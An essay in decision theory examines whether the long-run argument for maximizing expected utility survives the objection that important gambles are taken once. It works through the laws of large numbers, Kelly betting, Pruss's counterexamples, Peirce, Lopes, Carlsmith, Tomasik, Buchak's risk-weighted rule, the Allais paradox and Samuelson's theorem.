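# The Long-Run Argument for Expected Utility and the Objection from One-Shot Gambles

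## The argument from repeated gambles and its conditions

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in philosophy and economics, of how a person should choose without knowing how each option will turn out. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is an average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The long-run argument defends this rule by claiming that a person who follows it through a great many gambles will almost certainly do better than a person who follows any other. The standard objection is that some of the most important decisions come only once. A patient deciding on a dangerous operation will not face that choice a thousand times, so good and bad luck cannot even out. Other defences of the theory do not rely on repetition, chiefly proofs that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms already chooses as if maximizing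 expected utility, so the theory could survive without the long-run argument. But the long-run argument connects expected utility to what actually happens to people, and it needs more conditions than the short statement above suggests.

A probability-weighted average is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. When the results are amounts of some good, such as money or lives, this average is the option's expected value. Suppose a rescue team has two plans. The safe plan saves four people for certain. The risky plan has a 50% chance of saving ten people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 lives, against 4 for the safe plan. A single attempt at the risky plan cannot save exactly five people, because it saves either ten or none.

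Expected utility is the same average with utilities in place of amounts. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, or how strongly the chooser prefers it, and it need not rise in proportion to the amount of the good. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a person the richer that person is, so a rich man, but not a pauper, can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. A rescue team could treat lives the same way. If the utility of saving v people were √v, saving four people for certain would have a utility of 2 and the gamble would have an expected utility of 0.5 × √10, about 1.58, so the team would choose the safe plan. The team would then be risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a safer option to a riskier one with an equal or higher expected value. Economists usually model risk aversion this way, with a utility curve that flattens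 out. Hayden Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, finds no such flattening in the moral value of curing people: curing one more person of blindness matters as much however many others have already regained their sight. For now, let each life saved add one unit of utility, so that expected value and expected utility are equal.

### Why the higher average wins over many rounds

Suppose the team faces the same choice repeatedly, and the gambles are independent, so the result of one does not change the probabilities of another. After n rounds, the safe policy has saved 4n people, and the risky policy has saved ten times its number of successes. In a single round, the risky policy has a one-half chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy. Over ten rounds, it saves fewer only if it succeeds three times or fewer, and the probability of that is 176 in 1,024.

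| Rounds | Safe policy saves | Risky policy saves on average | Standard deviation | Chance that the risky policy saves fewer | Average shortfall when it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 4 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 16 | 17% | 14 |
| 100 | 400 | 500 | 50 | 1.8% | 23 |

The chance falls because the risky policy's expected lead grows faster than the spread of the total. The expected lead is one life per round, so it is n lives after n rounds. The spread grows more slowly because lucky rounds partly cancel unlucky ones. For independent gambles, the variances (the average squared distances from the mean) add up. Each round has a variance of 25, so n rounds have a variance of 25n and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 5√n. The expected lead is therefore n/(5√n) = √n/5 standard deviations, which is 0.2 after one round, 2 after a hundred and 20 after ten thousand.

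The shortfalls in the last column grow, though, so the rare bad result is worse in a longer series. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson raised this objection to people who accept a long series of favourable bets because a gain is virtually certain. He argued that the gain is still not completely certain, and that the improbable loss is very large.

Two theorems, both called the "law of large numbers", explain the pattern. Both relate the average result A of the first n gambles to the expected value μ of one gamble. According to the weak law, for any margin ε, however small, the probability that A differs from μ by more than ε goes to 0 as n grows. Mathematicians call this convergence in probability. According to the strong law, the averages over an infinite series of gambles converge to μ with probability 1, so for any margin there is a round after which the average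 stays within that margin of μ. Convergence in probability alone would allow the average to keep straying outside the margin forever, as long as it did so more and more rarely.

UC Santa Cruz's lecture notes *AMS 261* (2017) prove the weak law in one line. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average over n rounds misses the expected value μ by ε or more is at most σ²/(nε²), where σ² is the variance of one gamble. For the rescue team and a margin of one life, this bound is 25/n, or 25% after a hundred rounds. The bound is crude (the true figure is about 6%), but it holds for any gamble with that variance. The strong law is harder to prove, but for independent repetitions of one gamble it requires only a finite expected value.

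### The argument and three objections to it

R. A. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, presents the probabilist William Feller's (1968) version of the argument. If someone bets the same way on many independent, identical gambles, such as spins of a roulette wheel, then by the laws of large numbers the average utility per gamble is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected utility of one gamble. The option with the higher expected utility is therefore overwhelmingly likely to give the higher average, and the higher total over the same number of rounds, so maximizing expected utility is a good policy.

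Briggs confuses the weak and strong laws of large numbers. Briggs first states the weak law correctly but then paraphrases it as convergence with probability 1, which is the strong law. Briggs then describes the strong law by writing that at each round from some point on, the average is probably within the margin, which is the weak law. Under the strong law, it is probable that the average is within the margin at every round from some point on. The mistake matters little to the argument, because a person who will take finitely many gambles never reaches either limit.

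Briggs raises three objections. People choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, with different options and odds each time. It is therefore unclear why facts about endless repetition should bear on the choice, and a theorem about averages is not enough to show that they should.

The second objection is that the probabilities or the utilities may not be independent. In Briggs's medical example, if one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria have had time to spread. In the rescue case, suppose that all the risky attempts depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a new kind of boat floats. Then the risky policy saves ten people every time or nobody ever, and after a hundred rounds it still has a 50% chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy. Utilities are not independent when the value of one prize depends on the others.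 Winning $1 million on each of ten roulette games is not worth ten times as much as winning it on one. A rescue team whose utility was the square root of the total number of lives it ever saved would refuse a single gamble or a package of two, but accept a package of three.

Briggs's third objection is that the laws yield only probabilities. Even an event with probability 1 is not certain to happen, and the average result of an endless series of gambles could in principle differ from the expected value by any amount.

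### Schwarz's repair

Some of the trouble comes from stating the argument for endless repetitions of a single decision. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls that version silly in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*. He also objects that someone who minimized expected utility in the first 10^100 decisions and maximized it ever after would reach the same average in the limit as someone who always maximized it.

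Schwarz considers a person who faces a finite number n of decisions, which may differ from one another. The person has a strategy, a rule that picks one option in each decision. Let T be the total utility that the strategy yields. The mean of T is the sum of the expected utilities of the chosen options. If the decisions are independent, the variance of T is the sum of the variances of those options' utilities. Under some further assumptions, a general form of the central limit theorem implies that T approximately follows a bell curve with that mean and variance. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error for finite n. Since maximizing expected utility in every decision gives T the highest possible mean, this strategy is also likely to yield the most total utility.

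Alexander Pruss objected in the comments that totals do not converge to their means. After n fair bets of one unit each, the total is typically about √n away from zero, and only the average converges. Schwarz granted the point but held that being close is enough in a finite life. The comparison between two strategies depends on whether the expected lead grows faster than its spread. If the better strategy gains at least c on the other per decision on average, and the variance of each gain is at most v, then by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of its being behind after n independent decisions is at most v/(nc²). Stuart Armstrong had likewise found that gambles with different distributions average out if their variances are bounded.

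The repair rests on four conditions, the last of which Schwarz builds in by defining T as a sum:

1. Which decisions a person faces does not depend on what they chose earlier.
2. The person has probabilities for the results of all the decisions taken together, and on those probabilities the decisions are independent.
3. Means and variances are finite, and no one decision has stakes that dwarf the rest. Lindeberg's condition makes this precise.
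4. The utilities gained in separate decisions add up to the total utility.

This only partly meets the second objection. Schwarz expects that the independence of probabilities can be relaxed, since some versions of the central limit theorem don't require it. That is right when the correlation between decisions shrinks as they get further apart, but a common cause is harder to deal with, even a weak one. If every pair of rescue attempts had a correlation of just 0.04, the risky policy's expected lead would stay below one standard deviation however many rounds the team played. As for utilities, the fourth condition assumes what Briggs questioned, which is reasonable for lives but not for money. The third objection is much weaker now, because the conclusion is explicitly about probabilities. Over a hundred rounds, the risky policy has a 98.2% probability of saving at least as many people as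 the alternative. Schwarz thinks it fairly realistic to require that no single decision's stakes dominate the rest, but this condition excludes every one-shot gamble whose stakes exceed those of all the chooser's other decisions combined.

A finite life also makes the speed of convergence matter. Pruss (2011), in *Attitudes to risk and the law of large numbers*, observes that convergence is slowest for lopsided gambles, such as lotteries and insurance, where people most often depart from expected utility. If the rescue gamble is changed to a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 people, its expected value is still five lives, but the risky policy has a 90% chance of being behind after a hundred rounds and a 37% chance after a thousand. Its expected lead takes about 100,000 rounds to reach two standard deviations. Pruss does not think this justifies buying lottery tickets, because over a small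 number of draws a player will probably do even worse than the expected value.

### When a loss ends the series

The first condition fails whenever people stake what earlier gambles have left them. In Schwarz's example, a bettor starts with £1 and values money in proportion to its amount. On each toss of a fair coin, the bettor may stake everything, getting back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1.5, so a bettor who maximizes expected utility accepts every time. After ten tosses the expected wealth is £57.67, but the bettor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having £59,049 and a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of having nothing. If the tosses go on for ever, the bettor will lose everything with probability 1.

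This does not contradict the law of large numbers, because a bettor with nothing left cannot take the same gamble again, or any other. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the same gamble with and without the risk of ruin. A startup has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing. Investors who put all they have into such startups ten times running have about one chance in ten million of not going bankrupt. But an investor who receives a fresh £100,000 every year to put into a startup, and sets past profits aside, has an 89% chance after ten years of doing at least as well as someone who kept all the money in a bank without interest, since a single success is enough.

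The bettor with the coin can avoid ruin by staking only a fraction f of current wealth on each toss. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 2f, and tails by 1 − f. In a long series about half the tosses come up heads, so the long-run growth rate depends on ½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f), the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. This is greatest when its derivative is zero, which requires 1/(1 + 2f) = 1/(2(1 − f)) and gives f = ¼. This fraction is called the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. At a quarter, one head and one tail raise wealth by 12.5% (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125). Ten tosses with five heads turn £1 into £1.80, and the expected wealth after ten tosses is £3.25, far below the £57.67 expected from staking everything each time. At a stake of one half, a head and a tail leave wealth unchanged. Anyone who regularly stakes more than half will almost surely see their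 wealth shrink towards zero, even though every bet is favourable.

Kelly bettors are expected utility maximizers too, with the logarithm of wealth as their utility function. The long-run argument works for them because each toss adds an independent amount to the logarithm of their wealth. By the strong law of large numbers, the average growth per toss converges to its expected value, and with probability 1 the Kelly bettor eventually moves ahead of a rival who always stakes some other fraction, and stays ahead. So when gains multiply, the strategy that almost certainly does best in the long run is the one that maximizes expected log wealth, even for a person whose utility is not logarithmic.

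Someone who values every pound equally does not necessarily make a mistake by staking everything. For a fixed number of tosses, such a person could look at the probability of every final sum under every plan and would still prefer to stake it all, as the online discussion of *kelly betting vs expectation maximization* brings out. Logarithms are not a general solution either. A participant in the discussion of *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic* pointed out that one can construct bets that compound in utility itself, whatever the utility function. Only an upper limit on utility would stop the compounding.

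### Favourable bets that almost surely lose

An endless series of favourable bets can be a losing one, even if the bets are independent and there is no risk of bankruptcy. Pruss (2022) gives an example in *Expected utility maximization*. On day n, a person can give up half a unit of utility for a 1 in 2^n chance of winning 2^n units. The expected winnings are one unit, so each bet has an expected profit of half a unit. But the chances of winning, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, have a finite sum, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, events whose probabilities have a finite sum almost surely happen only finitely often. The person therefore almost surely stops winning at some point and loses half a unit every day after that. A similar problem arises in a finite series. Playing from day 101 to day 200 has an expected profit of 50 units, but the chance of winning anything is below 1 in 2^100, and a player who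 wins nothing loses 50 units.

Prizes that double every day violate the condition on stakes, but Pruss (2022), in *The Law of Large Numbers and infinite run payoffs*, gives a series of bets whose stakes grow more slowly. Bet n pays n units with probability 1/n² and otherwise loses 1/(2n). Its expected value is always positive, a little over 1/(2n). NYCU's *Laws of large numbers* gives Kolmogorov's condition, which says that the strong law holds even for gambles that are not identical if their variances divided by n² have a finite sum. Pruss's series meets this condition because the variance of each bet is at most 2. The strong law therefore holds, and the average result and the average expected value both go to zero. Yet the wins almost surely stop at some point, while the small losses continue and the total loss grows without bound. Someone who starts at the second bet has a chance of exactly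 one half of never winning.

A person who took every bet from the second to the thousandth and lost them all would be down only about 3.2 units, so the example is weak as a practical warning. It does show that the long-run argument needs the expected gain per bet to stay above some fixed positive amount, since here it shrinks towards zero. Pruss notes that if this condition held, a person who took every bet would almost surely end up ahead by an ever-growing margin. The conditions of the central limit theorem also exclude the series, but they guarantee little by themselves. If the expected gains are merely not negative, they ensure only that the chance of not being behind eventually exceeds any given figure below one half. A limit on utility would block the example too. If no win can exceed B, a bet with winning probability p is favourable only when the possible loss is below pB/(1 − p),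 so if the winning probabilities have a finite sum, the possible losses do too.

In the exchange under Schwarz's post, Pruss turned these cases into a dilemma. If it is irrational to follow a policy that almost surely ends up worse than another, then a person should refuse Pruss's bets, and maximizing expected utility is sometimes wrong. If that principle is false, it is hard to see why the near-certain success of maximizing in well-behaved series should be a reason to maximize. Schwarz replied that a good decision rule should agree with expected utility wherever the argument's conditions hold, and conceded that maximizing expected utility may be wrong elsewhere.

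A defender could consider only finite series and argue that the rescue team should accept a 1.8% chance of falling behind because the likely gain is large enough to compensate. But this judgement already assumes a way of weighing the sizes of gains and losses against their probabilities, which the argument was supposed to justify.

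## How to choose when a gamble is taken once

In "The Doctrine of Chances" (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a man who must draw a card from one of two packs. One pack holds 25 red cards and one black card, and the other holds 25 black cards and one red card. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, a black card eternal misery, and he will never draw again. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the mostly red pack, but he had trouble explaining why.

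The trouble came from Peirce's account of probability as a frequency. On this account, a 25/26 probability of red means that draws of this kind yield red about 25 times in 26 in the long run. The man's one draw will be either red or black. If it is black, he faces eternal misery, and having acted reasonably is little comfort. If it is red, he cannot show that he owes it to anything but luck. Peirce still held this view when he wrote in a lecture manuscript, *MS 472 (1903)*, that the doctrine of chances offers no sound inquiry into inferences about individual instances. A long life does not remove the difficulty, because a person takes only finitely many risks and their average may also miss the expected value. Peirce concluded that a whole life differs from the single draw only in degree.

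Peirce answered that logic requires people to care about more than their own fate. Their interests must extend to an unlimited community of all the beings they could ever have intellectual dealings with. Someone who cared equally about everyone who ever faces such a draw would want them all to use the red pack, because most of them would then be happy. The man need not be that selfless himself, as long as he sees that such a person's reasoning would be valid and imitates it. Peirce admitted that nobody can know whether the community will last forever, and asked only that people hope it will.

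*On expected utility*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), gives several reasons why an appeal to a community is not enough. Defenders of expected utility usually want their advice to hold even if nobody else faces a similar choice. Some people have goals that no one shares, like Carlsmith's Bob, who wants to eat as many corn fritters as possible and gains nothing when others eat them. A whole community can also fail together. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth, and everyone who reasons this way joins the effort to stop it, there is a 95% chance that all their work is wasted.

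Peirce's puzzle is easier for someone who treats probability as a degree of confidence, since a person can be 25/26 confident of a single red card. The choice is also easy because both packs offer the same two prizes, so the man only has to prefer the better chance of the better prize. The rescue team has to weigh a lower chance of success against a larger number of lives, and confidence in each outcome does not settle how to weigh them.

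### Lopes's case for the short run

The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 that people are right to treat one gamble differently from many. One of her examples was a colleague of Samuelson's, who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but was willing to take a hundred such bets. Wedell and Bockenholt point out in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run* (1990) that the chance of losing money over a hundred bets is below 1 in 2,000, compared with one half for a single bet.

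Lopes also simulated businesses that sold the St Petersburg gamble for $100. The seller tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payout (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected payout is infinite and exceeds any price the seller could charge. Yet after a million sales each, 90 of the 100 simulated businesses were still in profit.

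In their reply, *Risk* (1983), Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel proved that someone who refuses one bet but accepts a hundred violates either transitivity (if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C) or a dominance condition. The reasoning resembles an earlier argument of Samuelson's. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. Then after any 99 results he would rather stop than bet again, so 99 bets should seem better to him than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 should seem better than 99, and so on down to zero, so he should prefer making no bets to making 100.

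The proof does not apply to someone who would accept the bet after a few wins. It also relies on a strong form of dominance to rank stopping after 99 bets above taking all 100. Stopping does not leave the colleague richer in every case, since he would have won the last bet half the time. Stopping is better only if he may judge the last bet separately from the first 99, and a person who cares about the risk of the whole package will dispute that.

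In a later paper, *When time is of the essence*, Lopes (1996) suggests that people choose whatever is most likely to leave them better off than the alternative. Lopes also defends rules based on probabilities for people with an aspiration level, a result they want to reach. That makes sense for a tenant who needs exactly $100 to avoid eviction. As a general rule, though, choosing whatever will probably turn out better can rank options in a circle. Suppose one plan saves three people for certain, a second has a 60% chance of saving four and otherwise saves nobody, and a third has a 40% chance of saving six and otherwise saves two. The second plan has a 60% chance of beating the first, and the first has a 60% chance of beating the third. But if the two risky plans are independent, the third has a 64% chance of beating the second.

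Some evidence suggests that choices about single gambles are also less consistent. Wedell and Bockenholt asked 55 students about pairs of bets, one with a likely small prize and the other with an unlikely large one. For a single play, students often chose the bet with the likely prize but put a higher price on the other. Fifty-four showed at least one such reversal, and 63% of those showed fewer when they imagined playing ten times, while 15% showed more. This makes people's actual choices about single gambles an unreliable guide to how they ought to choose, though it doesn't refute Lopes.

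### Expected utility without repetition

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility a foundation that does not involve repetition. They began with a person's preferences among lotteries, each played once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility lists four axioms for these preferences. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circles like the one above. Continuity requires that if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one.

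The fourth axiom, independence, causes most of the disagreement. Take any lotteries L₁, L₂ and L₃ and any probability p above zero. Then:

L₁ is at least as good as L₂ if and only if a gamble that gives L₁ with probability p and L₃ otherwise is at least as good as one that gives L₂ with probability p and L₃ otherwise.

The reasoning behind it is that the choice of mixture makes no difference if L₃ comes up. If L₃ doesn't come up, the person gets either L₁ or L₂, so their preference between those two should decide which mixture to choose.

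Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms has a utility function and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find the rescue team's function, we can set the utility of saving nobody at 0 and of saving ten people at 1, and ask the team what chance of saving ten in a single gamble would be exactly as good as saving four for certain. If the team answers 40%, the utility of saving four is 0.4, and each life counts the same. A team with the square-root utility described earlier would answer 63%, which is 2/√10.

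So a team can refuse the one-shot gamble and still maximize expected utility. The square-root team does this, since its expected utility is 1.58 if it gambles and 2 if it refuses. The one-shot objection is therefore stronger against maximizing expected value, which does not allow a curved utility function. But the theorem derives utilities from preferences, so the team cannot use it to decide whether to prefer the gamble. The Encyclopedia also notes that long-run arguments lost favour as fewer theorists regarded utility as a real quantity. If utility only represents preferences, it is unclear why anyone should want to accumulate as much of it as possible.

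A team whose utility is a count of lives, each weighted equally, can't justify refusing the gamble by saying that each additional life adds less utility. It must accept the gamble or give up one of the axioms.

### One person for certain, or a 1% chance of a thousand

Carlsmith accepts such gambles even at long odds. His example is a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The gamble saves ten people in expectation, but it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Carlsmith does not think the long-run argument can justify taking it, because the choice may come only once. He offers three arguments that do not depend on repetition.

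One argument builds the long shot out of ordinary gambles. Suppose a person is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and an even chance of saving twice as many. Seven such swaps in a row turn saving one person for certain into a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128 people. The 1% chance of saving a thousand is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so it must be better than the certain rescue. The argument also works for someone who is somewhat reluctant to gamble. If they would swap a certain rescue for an even chance of saving 2.5 times as many, the ratio in the rescue team's choice, they end up with a 1 in 128 chance of saving about 610, which is still worse than the long shot. The argument fails for someone who requires more than about 2.7 times as many at each step. A person with square-root utility, for example, requires four times as many.

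Another argument starts with a gamble in which one ball is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and a thousand people all live if it is ball 1 and all die otherwise. Suppose Bob, one of the thousand, is saved by ball 2 instead. According to the argument, this makes the gamble no better or worse, since the balls are equally likely. Repeating the change for other people until every ball saves ten turns the gamble into a certainty of saving ten, so the two must be equally good. The weak point is the claim that each change makes no difference. A person who dislikes risk will say that even the first change is a slight improvement, because it makes it less likely that everyone dies.

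Carlsmith's remaining argument is from the point of view of the people in danger. Suppose a thousand people are drowning, and the safe option saves one of them chosen at random. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of living, compared with 1% under the gamble. All thousand would want the rescuer to gamble, and Carlsmith asks in what sense a rescuer who refuses is helping them.

Brian Tomasik proves the general result in *Why Maximize Expected Value?* (2007). Let N people need the same help, and let T be the number who will get it, chosen at random from the N. If T turns out to be t, each person's chance of being helped is t/N. Averaging over the possible values of T gives each person a chance of E(T)/N, where E(T) is the expected value of T. This chance doesn't depend on how widely T varies. If ten people are waiting for the rescue team, the safe plan gives each a 40% chance of rescue and the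 risky plan gives each 50%.

This argument works for a choice made only once. Tomasik imagines that two million people will come into existence tomorrow, suffer an hour of torture and vanish, and that no other sentient being will ever exist except the chooser. Pressing a blue button spares one of them for certain, and pressing a red button has a one-in-a-million chance of sparing them all. If the blue button picks that person at random, each person has a one-in-two-million chance of being spared, and the red button doubles that chance.

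The vote is no longer unanimous if everyone knows whom the safe option will save. If it is Ann, the gamble lowers her chance of being saved from 100% to 1% and raises the chance for each of the other 999 from zero to 1%. Carlsmith replies that this knowledge should not matter, since otherwise people should pay large sums to stop the rescuer from learning Ann's name. That may be right, but it is a further moral claim, because the gamble now takes a certain rescue away from Ann.

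The argument also assumes that everyone who benefits would benefit equally. If some people would avoid malaria and others a cold, they need a way to weigh a chance of avoiding one against a chance of avoiding the other. Tomasik concedes that assuming they would maximize their own expected utility begs the question. The argument further assumes that people care only about their own chances. Suppose a village of a thousand people can either save 500 of them for certain, picked at random, or take a 51% chance of saving everyone. The gamble gives each villager a slightly better chance of living, but a villager who wants the village to survive could reasonably vote against it.

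Tomasik tries other defences of the red button. One uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of reality. If a quantum event determines whether the button works, it spares all two million people in a small fraction of branches. This defence doesn't work when the uncertainty is about a fact of logic or mathematics, which is the same in every branch. Tomasik ultimately finds it intuitive that a possible outcome should matter in proportion to its probability, and thinks this needs no further justification.

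### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak denies that an outcome's weight in a decision should always be proportional to its probability. On Buchak's view, two people can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, and still reasonably give different weight to the worse possibilities. Expected utility theory does not represent this difference separately. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), does so by adding a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

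To apply it, list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst one, which the person is sure to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak gives the example of Rhoda, a cautious person with r(p) = p². For her, the safe rescue is worth 4 and the risky one is worth 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, even though she counts every life equally and knows the chance of success is one half.

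Suppose a gamble has three outcomes with utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Its REU is 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14, and its expected utility is 4.8. The REU is lower because Rhoda in effect gives the worst outcome a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.3, and the best a weight of 0.16 instead of 0.4.

Rhoda can be hard to tell apart from someone with square-root utility. For any gamble that saves x people with probability p and otherwise nobody, Rhoda's value is p²x, which is the square of p√x, so the two rank all such gambles the same way. Their rankings can differ when the worst outcome isn't zero. Suppose the team has already saved a thousand people. The square-root team now accepts the risky rescue, because its utility curve is nearly straight between 1,000 and 1,010. Rhoda still refuses, because she values the risky rescue at 1,002.5 and the safe one at 1,004. Her reluctance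 comes only from how the outcomes are spread, not from thinking that later lives matter less.

This also puts Rhoda in conflict with the ten people she might rescue. Each of them will either live or die, so each wants the plan that gives them the higher chance of living, even if they are as cautious as Rhoda. All ten would choose the risky plan, but Rhoda would choose the safe one on their behalf. Anyone who applies REU to other people's lives has to explain why the spread in the total number saved should override what every one of those people wants.

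Choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 separate REU from every version of expected utility with a curve. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will come up:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Option D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

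Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain, and also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. A and B are the same on tickets 12 to 100, so preferring A means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0). C and D are also the same on those tickets, so preferring D means the reverse. Together, these preferences violate independence, because the choice between A and B differs from the choice between C and D only in the prize on the shared tickets.

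REU permits both preferences. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. For Rhoda, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so she prefers A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so she prefers D. Losing a guarantee lowers a gamble's value for her much more than a one-percentage-point drop in an already small chance of winning.

A defender of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes, for example by treating "nothing, after turning down a sure million" as worse than plain nothing. Buchak objects that if outcomes can be divided as finely as one likes, almost any choices will count as maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew found a redescription that avoids this problem, but in one of Buchak's examples it assigns a higher utility to a gamble's worst outcome than to its best.

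Pettigrew also objects that Rhoda's values are bad estimates. Suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline to bet. Each bet pays 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and declining pays 50. She values the bets at 25 each and declining at 50, whereas someone who maximizes expected utility values all three at 50. However the coin lands, Rhoda's squared errors add up to 6,250 and the other person's to 5,000. Buchak replies that these numbers are meant to rank options, not to predict what they will yield, and accepts that this is a disadvantage of the theory. The reply seems fair, since the risky rescue's expected value of five lives was not a prediction either.

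### Turning down free information

R. A. Briggs, whose encyclopedia entry set out the objections to the long-run argument, has a more practical objection to REU, about choices made in sequence. Suppose that before Rhoda chooses between A and B, someone offers to pay her a small bonus to hear whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. The bonus is too small to make her prefer B to A.

If she learns that the ticket is among the first eleven, A is worth 1 to her and B is worth (10/11)² × 2, about 1.65, so she will choose B. If she learns that it is not, both options pay $1 million. Listening is therefore equivalent to taking B plus the bonus, which she now likes less than A. So if she foresees this, she refuses the information and takes A. Her strategy is dominated, because she would have been richer whichever ticket came up if she had listened, collected the bonus and still chosen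 A.

Buchak's reply depends on how a person should plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later decision and treats those future choices as fixed. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it. Resolute Rhoda listens, takes the bonus and chooses A, so Briggs's objection does not apply to her. For sophisticated Rhoda, Buchak denies that A plus the bonus was ever available, because she cannot choose it at any one moment. She can choose to listen now, but she can't now make her later self choose A. Briggs answers that the strategy is available because Rhoda can perform each step when its time comes.

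Buchak thinks this answer mixes two pictures of a person. Sophisticated choice makes sense if Rhoda's earlier and later selves are like two people, neither of whom controls the other. Two people can each act reasonably and still reach a result that both like less than one they could have reached together, which is unfortunate but not irrational. If Rhoda is a single agent who acts over time, she can choose whole plans, and it is strange for her to treat her own future decisions as beyond her control. Buchak leaves open which picture is right, but suggests that resolute choice may be better for anyone who thinks a person's stages have a unity that separate people lack.

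The reply makes REU consistent, but Rhoda has a problem either way. If she is sophisticated, she gives up money to avoid learning something true and relevant. If she is resolute, she keeps the money, but on hearing that the ticket is among the first eleven, she must choose A while thinking that B is now much better. A person who maximizes expected utility has neither problem, because by independence, if they prefer A to B at the outset, they will still prefer it after hearing that news.

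## Whether one choice should be judged as part of a lifetime of choices

Samuelson's colleague turned down a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would have taken a hundred such bets. He said that he would feel the loss more than the gain, and that one toss was not enough for the law of averages to work in his favour. People can rarely buy a hundred such bets as a package, but they take small risks all the time, with their savings, commutes and meals, and over a lifetime these add up to something like the package. If the colleague is right to want the hundred bets, he may be making a mistake by refusing them when they come one at a time.

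### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson thought the colleague should refuse the package too. The theorem in *Risk and Uncertainty* applies to people who maximize expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way. For a hundred bets, that means every level from $9,900 below their present wealth to $19,800 above it.

The proof puts expected utilities into the argument that led back from 100 bets to none. If the colleague has x dollars after 99 bets and would refuse another, then

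½u(x + 200) + ½u(x − 100) < u(x).

Averaging both sides over every x he could have by then gives the expected utility of 100 bets on the left and of 99 bets on the right. The same comparison holds at each earlier step.

Samuelson suggested that the colleague should have asked to divide the risk instead of multiplying it, by making a hundred bets of $1 against $2. He could then lose at most $100 in total, and most utility curves are nearly straight over so small a range.

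The philosopher Johanna Thoma explains in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) that the assumption about wealth is stronger than it looks. Anyone who refuses the bet at some level of wealth values the next $200 less than the last $100 they already have. If they refuse it at every level, the value of each further $100 falls so fast that the $100 taking them from $1,900 to $2,000 above their present wealth is worth less than a ten-thousandth of the $100 they could lose now. Such a person would turn down nearly any large gamble, however good the odds.

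The colleague's own explanation fits a less extreme utility function. Suppose a dollar of net loss matters 2.5 times as much to him as a dollar of net gain. One bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 to him, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = 25, so he accepts them. He maximizes expected utility in both cases, and the theorem doesn't apply to him because he would accept a single bet once he was $100 ahead.

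In 1999 the economist Stephen Ross found a general condition under which people accept a long enough series of favourable bets, even if they would refuse each one alone. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, states it for independent bets whose sizes are not too uneven. If U(x) is the utility of ending up x better off, the condition is that U(x)e^(ax) goes to 0 as x goes to minus infinity, for every a above zero. This means utility must fall more slowly than exponentially as losses mount. The probability of a heavy loss shrinks roughly exponentially as the series gets longer, which outweighs this slower fall in utility.

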